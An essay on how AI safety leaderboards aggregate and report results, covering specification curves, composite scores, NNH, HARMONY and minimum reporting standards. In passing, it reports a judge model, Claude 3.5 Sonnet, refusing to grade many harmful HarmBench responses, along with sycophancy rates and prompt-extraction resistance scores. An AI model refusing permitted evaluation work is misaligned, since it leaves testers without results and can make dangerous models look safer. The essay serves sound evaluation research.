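Weak specifications can dilute the results of strong ones. Suppose a scorer mislabels a share e of safe responses as unsafe and the same share of unsafe responses as safe. Every measured effect shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size, so if e is 25%, a true fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 5. If nine specifications use this scorer and nine use a perfect one, the median is −7.5 points. A company that wanted to play down a harmful result could shrink the median further by adding more weak specifications.

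The usual reply is that a multiverse should contain only valid specifications. The keyword scorer therefore doesn't belong in a safety curve once the analyst knows that it scores agents' reasoning incorrectly. Simonsohn and colleagues also exclude redundant specifications, since near-copies of an option give that option extra weight. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) offers a framework for deciding which alternatives are interchangeable. But validity is often a matter of degree, so it's better to show the results for each option separately than to rely on the median.

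A more serious problem is that the result depends on which analytic choices someone decides to list. In the study of political attitudes, 49% of specifications were significant, but the figure would have been about 74% if Steegen and colleagues had not considered counting women who were dating one partner as being in a relationship. The multi-agent scaffold's results also depend heavily on which of Gringras's two lists a reader consults.

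Theory often doesn't determine which specifications belong on the list. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, point out that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Steegen and colleagues accept that the list is subjective but argue that reporting a single specification is much more misleading. That seems right, but the list's subjectivity is a reason to publish it before seeing the data, as Simonsohn and colleagues suggest.

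Gringras registered a list of 29 choices. Even with two options each, these would give about 537 million specifications, far too many to run. The two published curves cover only some of the choices. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample when there are too many combinations. A random sample of 384 specifications from the full set would include each option about 192 times and take roughly as much computing as the wider curve.

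Multiverse analysis also can't detect a mistake that every specification shares. The first version of the 18-specification curve, for example, didn't account for the same items appearing many times in the data. Correcting this turned 13 of the 36 ReAct and multi-agent results from nonsignificant to significant. A curve also can't reveal a mistake in code it doesn't cover. The bug that read the word "I" as an answer, for example, was in a separate scorer for the commercial agent frameworks.

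A curve can't vary how the tester collected the data either. In the map-reduce scaffold, the calls that handled the sub-questions usually didn't receive the multiple-choice options. Gringras tested five models on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items with the options restored. This recovered about 60% of the safe responses that map-reduce had lost overall, but the effect varied widely by model, with 91% of the loss recovered for Opus and none for Llama 4. Scores could fall under all 18 specifications, and the curve still wouldn't show how much of the fall came from the missing options, because no reanalysis can put them back.

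## What safety leaderboards report and what they should report

Readers can see that a scaffold or a language affects two models differently only if a tester ran both conditions and published each model's results. Safety leaderboards tend to publish a lot of detail about benchmarks but much less about test conditions.

### Current practice

Four leaderboards show the range of current practice. HELM Safety comes from Stanford, and AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking that combines safety with capability. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

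| Leaderboard | Headline result | Test conditions | Published breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Mean of five benchmarks, equally weighted | One | Benchmark scores and individual responses |
| AILuminate | Grade for the share of responses that break its safety rules | Separate grades by language, and for models with and without safety filters | Grades for 12 hazards |
| Libra-Leaderboard | Mean of up to 57 datasets, combined with a capability score | Attack methods count as extra datasets | Score on each dataset |
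| DeepSight | Mean safety rate over all datasets | Separate rankings for text and images | Rates for six risk categories |

HELM Safety, which has grown from 24 models at launch to 81, runs each benchmark under a single condition, even where the original had several. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a catalogue of benchmark data, HELM sends each harmful request directly, while the original evaluation wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods. HELM also runs SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt, while that benchmark's creators tested each model in two settings, according to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*. Using one condition prevents opposite effects across conditions from cancelling out, but the score doesn't show how a model behaves under any other condition. HELM releases individual responses, so anyone can recalculate the results with different weights.

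AILuminate's grades run from Poor to Excellent and mostly compare a system's violations with those of a reference built from two small open-weight models. "Good" covers systems with 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's violations. A change of condition could therefore more than double a system's violations, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the reference, without changing its grade.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which gives the French results, lists bare models separately from systems with added safety filters. It also names three systems whose developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark measures a "Resilience Gap", the fall in a system's score under attack. None of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary test, but the benchmark does not name the models, which makes its results less useful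 to a buyer.

Libra-Leaderboard averages attack methods together with ordinary datasets, so opposite effects could cancel in a model's mean. The full table shows differences that the averages hide. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety average in the first release, at 0.90, but scored only 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its hidden prompt. GPT-4o averaged 0.88 and scored 0.85 on that test. The averages also can't all cover the same datasets, because only 19 of the 25 models have a score on SafeText, a test about physical safety.

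In DeepSight's text results, reasoning models were 6 and 8 points less safe than other models in two risk categories and 2 points safer in two others. On image tests, they were 2.5 points safer overall. The two groups contain different models, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### One table, several winners

The choice of summary can change which model looks safest. This table gives Gringras's sycophancy results for five models as the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The last four columns are calculated from the first four.

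| | No scaffold | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Mean | Worst | Mean rank | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 44.7 | 32.2 | 1.50 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 1.75 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 3.25 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 3.50 | 3.4 |
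| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 5.00 | 19.0 |

Opus has the best mean and the best mean rank, GPT-5.2 has the best worst case, and Mistral has the smallest range. A robustness score that measured only the average change from the "no scaffold" condition would rank Llama 4 first, with a gain of 7.7 points, even though it had the lowest score in each of the four conditions.

A composite such as the mean uses all the data, so it has less random error than a single cell. It's also the right basis for choosing a model if its weights match how often a company will use each condition. Here, equal weights make map-reduce 25% of the average, and Opus leads by 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise with 500 items. Opus would lose that lead if map-reduce counted for more than about 29%.

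Even the kind of average matters. HiveTrace, which ranks safety filters, uses the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) because a low score pulls it down more. On the sycophancy results, this puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus, 43.8 to 43.2. Li and colleagues use a milder penalty to combine safety x and capability y, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

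A model with 90% safety and 50% capability scores 64%, while one with 70% on both scores 70%. Opus is still ahead by 0.4 points when we extend the same formula to the four sycophancy conditions.

The full matrix lets a company look up the condition it plans to use. It would choose GPT-5.2 for map-reduce and Opus for the other three conditions. But splitting the results into many cells leaves less data in each. Most of Libra-Leaderboard's dataset scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 items per cell. A true score of 80% would then have a standard error of about 9 points, so many of the differences between neighbouring cells could be noise.

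For misuse, the worst score is often the most relevant figure, because an attacker can choose the condition. But adding conditions can lower the worst score and can't raise it, so models are comparable only if they're tested under the same ones. Noise also lowers it. If a model's true rate were 43% in all four conditions and the errors were independent, its lowest measured rate would be about 2 points below that on average. The worst score also matters less to a company that doesn't use the condition that produced it. For example, a company that never uses map-reduce has little reason to reject Opus for its map-reduce score.

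Ranks and win rates help combine benchmarks with different scales, since a benchmark with widely spread scores can't dominate the total. But a lead of 0.2 points counts the same as a lead of 13.6. Ranks and win rates also depend on which other models are in the table. Adding two near-copies of Mistral Large 2 would push Opus from third to fifth under map-reduce and give GPT-5.2 the best mean rank, even though neither model's responses would change.

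Ranks and averages can also disagree on real leaderboards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results in four risk categories. GPT-5 had a higher average than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.93 to 0.90, but Claude led in two categories and tied in a third. GPT-5's advantage came from the fourth category, system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81.

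Leaderboards could also report each scaffold's average effect, its spread, and the number of models that improved and declined. ReAct raised resistance to sycophancy by 0.3 points on average, but only DeepSeek improved (by 6.8 points) and the other four models declined slightly. Counting four declines would be misleading because none of them is distinguishable from zero, so it is better to count only changes whose confidence intervals exclude zero and list the rest as unresolved. Without correction for multiple tests, ReAct then has one improvement and four unresolved changes, and map-reduce has one improvement, one decline and three unresolved changes. Readers can't choose a model from this summary, but they can see when they need to check the results for their own.

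### The safety scorecard and number needed to harm

Gringras proposes a scorecard for developers to include in model cards, the documents that describe a model at release. Its main part is a matrix of safety rates by benchmark and configuration. It also records whether the tester registered the study in advance, blinded the scorers, checked their agreement and ran a specification curve analysis. The scorecard deliberately omits a composite score.

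The scorecard adds a measure from medicine, number needed to harm (NNH):

NNH = 1 / |safety rate with scaffold − safety rate without|

Map-reduce's 7.3-point drop in pooled safety gives a number needed to harm (NNH) of 1/0.073, or one extra unsafe response for about every 14 items. Many people find this easier to understand than a difference in percentages.

The pooled figure describes few of the models well. The number needed to harm (NNH) is about 6 for Opus, 7 for DeepSeek, 14 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Mistral. Llama 4 and Gemini have no NNH because they improved slightly.

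On sycophancy, the NNH formula gives about 6 for Opus and 5 for Llama 4, even though Opus had one extra sycophantic answer for every 6 items and Llama 4 had one fewer for every 5. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, which hides this difference in direction. The pooled change of +0.4 points gives an NNH of 250, which would describe a slight improvement as a rare harm. Gringras says that NNH has a natural interpretation when safety falls, so the problem is reporting it for every configuration.

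Uncertainty is also awkward to express as an NNH. The average sycophancy effect on the five models has a 95% interval of about −1.9 to +2.4 points. The equivalent NNH range runs from one extra failure in 53 items, through infinity when the effect is zero, to one fewer failure in 42. Signed changes in percentage points avoid both problems, and a leaderboard could add NNH only for models that clearly got worse.

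Pooling results across models also affects the scorecard's colours. The scorecard marks a change green if it is no worse than −2 points, so the pooled sycophancy cell for map-reduce is green. Opus's fall of 16.8 points appears only in the separate charts for each model.

### HARMONY and uneven benchmarks

A leaderboard could keep its average and add a warning when the average is unrepresentative. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose HARMONY, a measure of how evenly one model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. They form the subdomains by grouping items on which the model's predicted answers are similar. They then calculate

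pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ, where Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²)

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(k)

Here wᵢ is subdomain i's share of the items, sᵢ is the model's score on it, μ is the overall score and k is the number of subdomains. The value of b depends on how spread out the scores are and is at least 2 percentage points. A subdomain gets less weight as its score moves away from the overall score. HARMONY approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the weight and is 1 when all subdomains have equal weight.

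Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 benchmarks and 36 models and recommend reporting it next to accuracy. It can identify a benchmark where most items belong to one subject, or where one small subject has an unusual score. But it can miss the kind of cancellation that matters most here, as three invented sets of scores on four equally large subdomains show:

| Subdomain scores | Mean | HARMONY |
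|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 80%, 80%, 40%, 40% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 0% | 60% | 0.79 |

In the second row, every subdomain is 20 points from the mean, so they all get the same weight and HARMONY is perfect. If a safeguard changed a model's scores from the first row to the second, the model's average and HARMONY would stay the same. With two equally large subdomains, such as BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions, HARMONY is always 1. Real subdomains rarely balance this exactly, but a leaderboard should still publish the lowest and highest subdomain scores next to HARMONY.

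### Portfolios in place of one ranking

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) propose publishing several rankings instead of one. They analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The votes cover 52 models and 116 languages, and measure preference rather than safety.

Many votes cancelled out because people disagreed about the same pair of models. Much of the disagreement corresponded to differences in language. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

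Their solution is a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one predicts each vote well enough. One way to build it is to start with the ranking that covers the most votes, then keep adding the ranking that covers the most remaining votes until the number of votes covered reaches a target. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking at the same margin of error.

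The 96% is less impressive than it looks because a vote counts as covered if any of the rankings fits it. A ranking and its exact reverse could together cover every decisive vote, even if nobody knew in advance which one to use. A portfolio of rankings is useful only when a reader can tell which ranking applies.

A company usually knows which scaffold it will use. If it used all four sycophancy conditions equally often, it could choose Opus for three of them and GPT-5.2 for map-reduce, and 48% of answers would be non-sycophantic, compared with 44.7% for the best single model. The true gain is probably a little smaller because of the winner's curse.

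### When a higher rank supports a choice

Even a well-chosen average can't support every comparison between neighbouring models. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, sets out a procedure for deciding when a higher rank means a better system. It was published in September 2026 and covers leaderboards for capability, but the same checks apply to safety:

1. State what the score should represent, including the mix of tasks and who or what judges success.
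2. Check that both systems have results for every part of that mix. If they don't, the comparison is "unsupported".
3. Check whether expert labels and automatic scores choose different winners.
4. Calculate an interval for the difference, and call the comparison "underpowered" if the interval includes zero or the difference is less than 2 points.
5. Check whether a different mix of tasks would change the conclusion.

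A comparison that passes every check is "stable". Huang applied the procedure to the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, weighting its 12 software projects equally. Of the 45 pairs, 5 were stable, 39 were underpowered and 1 depended on the mix. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no interval excluded zero. More tasks wouldn't settle every pair, because some true differences may be smaller than 2 points.

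The other checks also matter in practice. On AgentRewardBench, a test of web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labeled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when the judge model GPT-4o-mini labeled them. One of the four agents had no results on one part of the test. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, o4-mini's success rate on telecom tasks ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test. If a leaderboard published only one of those figures, readers could infer very little about the others.

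By these rules, Opus's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.2 in the sycophancy table is underpowered. The comparison of Opus and Gemini across all four of Gringras's benchmarks is unsupported because Gemini has no valid sycophancy results.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for a headline score is that people have to make decisions. A buyer needs to choose a model, and a regulator may have to approve or reject one. Neither can do that just by looking at a table with hundreds of cells.

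A rule for making decisions from safety scores doesn't have to weight every condition equally. A buyer can weight each condition's score by how often they expect that condition to occur, which gives a single number that fits their use. A regulator can require a minimum score in every condition in which a product will be used. Both need the separate results, which they can't recover from a composite score.

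A second argument is that large tables invite cherry-picking. A developer with a mediocre model can usually find one cell where it did well, and a larger table will have more cells that look good by chance. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by deciding before testing how it will calculate the headline score, and by always showing the full table with that score. Publishing only one number wouldn't prevent cherry-picking, because a developer could still choose between a mean that favours Opus and a harmonic mean that favours GPT-5.2.

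The cost of testing more conditions is a stronger objection. Testing five models on 500 short questions in four conditions takes 10,000 responses. Using two languages and two answer formats would raise that to 40,000. Agent tests can cost far more per response.

A fractional factorial design can save money by testing only a balanced selection of the possible combinations. Five factors with two levels each have 32 combinations. Testing a well-chosen 16 is enough to estimate every factor's average effect and every interaction between two factors, if interactions among three or more are negligible. If the tester runs all 16 on every model, they can estimate these effects separately for each model.

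Testing too few combinations can hide the interactions the tests are meant to find. Suppose a tester varies language, answer format and scaffold, but runs only four of the eight combinations. In the standard half design, the data can't separate the scaffold's effect from the interaction between language and format, so a real interaction could look like a scaffold effect or cancel one out.

It is often simpler to start with fewer items. If about 27% of scores change between conditions, as in the sycophancy test, a test with 100 paired items has about an 85% chance of finding a statistically significant result when the true change is 15 points. Using 100 items would cut the number of responses from 10,000 to 2,000. The tester could then run more items, preferably new ones, on models with large changes. This first pass can find large reversals, but it would miss many 5-point changes, so it can't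 prove that a model has no reversals.

### What official guidance requires

Official guidance lets leaderboards test only one condition. Gringras notes that neither the EU AI Act nor NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's early 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, requires paired answer formats or tests with scaffolds. The EU law requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but this wording doesn't specify which conditions a developer should compare.

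AI companies already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted the practice first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Gringras, they haven't extended it to the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness benchmarks in their model cards.

Gringras recommends requiring developers to report both multiple-choice and open-ended results, and to test agents with at least one scaffold that breaks up the original question, as map-reduce does. Auditors would also have to check how many safety-critical instructions reach the final calls inside a scaffold.

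A smaller experiment with 220 items and five models supports testing both answer formats. Sycophancy resistance was 19.6 points higher with open-ended answers than with multiple choice, and bias safety on BBQ was 4.8 points higher, but scores on MMLU's general-knowledge questions were 9.2 points lower. The sycophancy gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus. An answer key scored one format and a judge model scored the other, so the gaps may partly reflect the scoring. Whether they come from the format or the scoring, the gaps are a good reason for a leaderboard to state both next to each result.

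The case for requiring every developer to run the same map-reduce scaffold is less convincing. The results would be informative for products that split up tasks that way, but they could unfairly penalise a model that will never run in such a product. The evidence better supports requiring developers to test the scaffolds their products will use.

### A minimum report

A leaderboard can keep its headline score if it adds four things.

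- **Common items.** Every model should have the same items in every condition, and the main comparison should use only those items.
- **Missing results.** A blank cell should stay visible, with a reason, and the leaderboard should count unreadable or ungraded responses. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tried as a judge, graded only 72.8% of one model's HarmBench responses because it often refused to grade harmful text. Dropping the rest could make a dangerous model look safer.
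- **Each model's change.** Readers need the direction and size of each effect, with a confidence interval.
- **An interaction test.** A leaderboard that reports effects in opposite directions should also use Gail and Simon's test.

For sycophancy under map-reduce, the core of such a report could be this short:

| | Items per condition | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 500 | +18.8 pp | +13.9 to +23.7 |
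| GPT-5.2 | about 485 | +3.3 pp | −2.9 to +9.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 500 | +1.2 pp | −4.6 to +7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 500 | −4.2 pp | −10.0 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 500 | −16.8 pp | −22.8 to −10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no valid records | unknown | unknown |

Like the earlier standard errors, these intervals do not account for the pairing of items. The report would also need to include each model's count of unreadable answers on this benchmark. Gringras's interaction test, which covers all three scaffolds, gives χ² = 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻³²).
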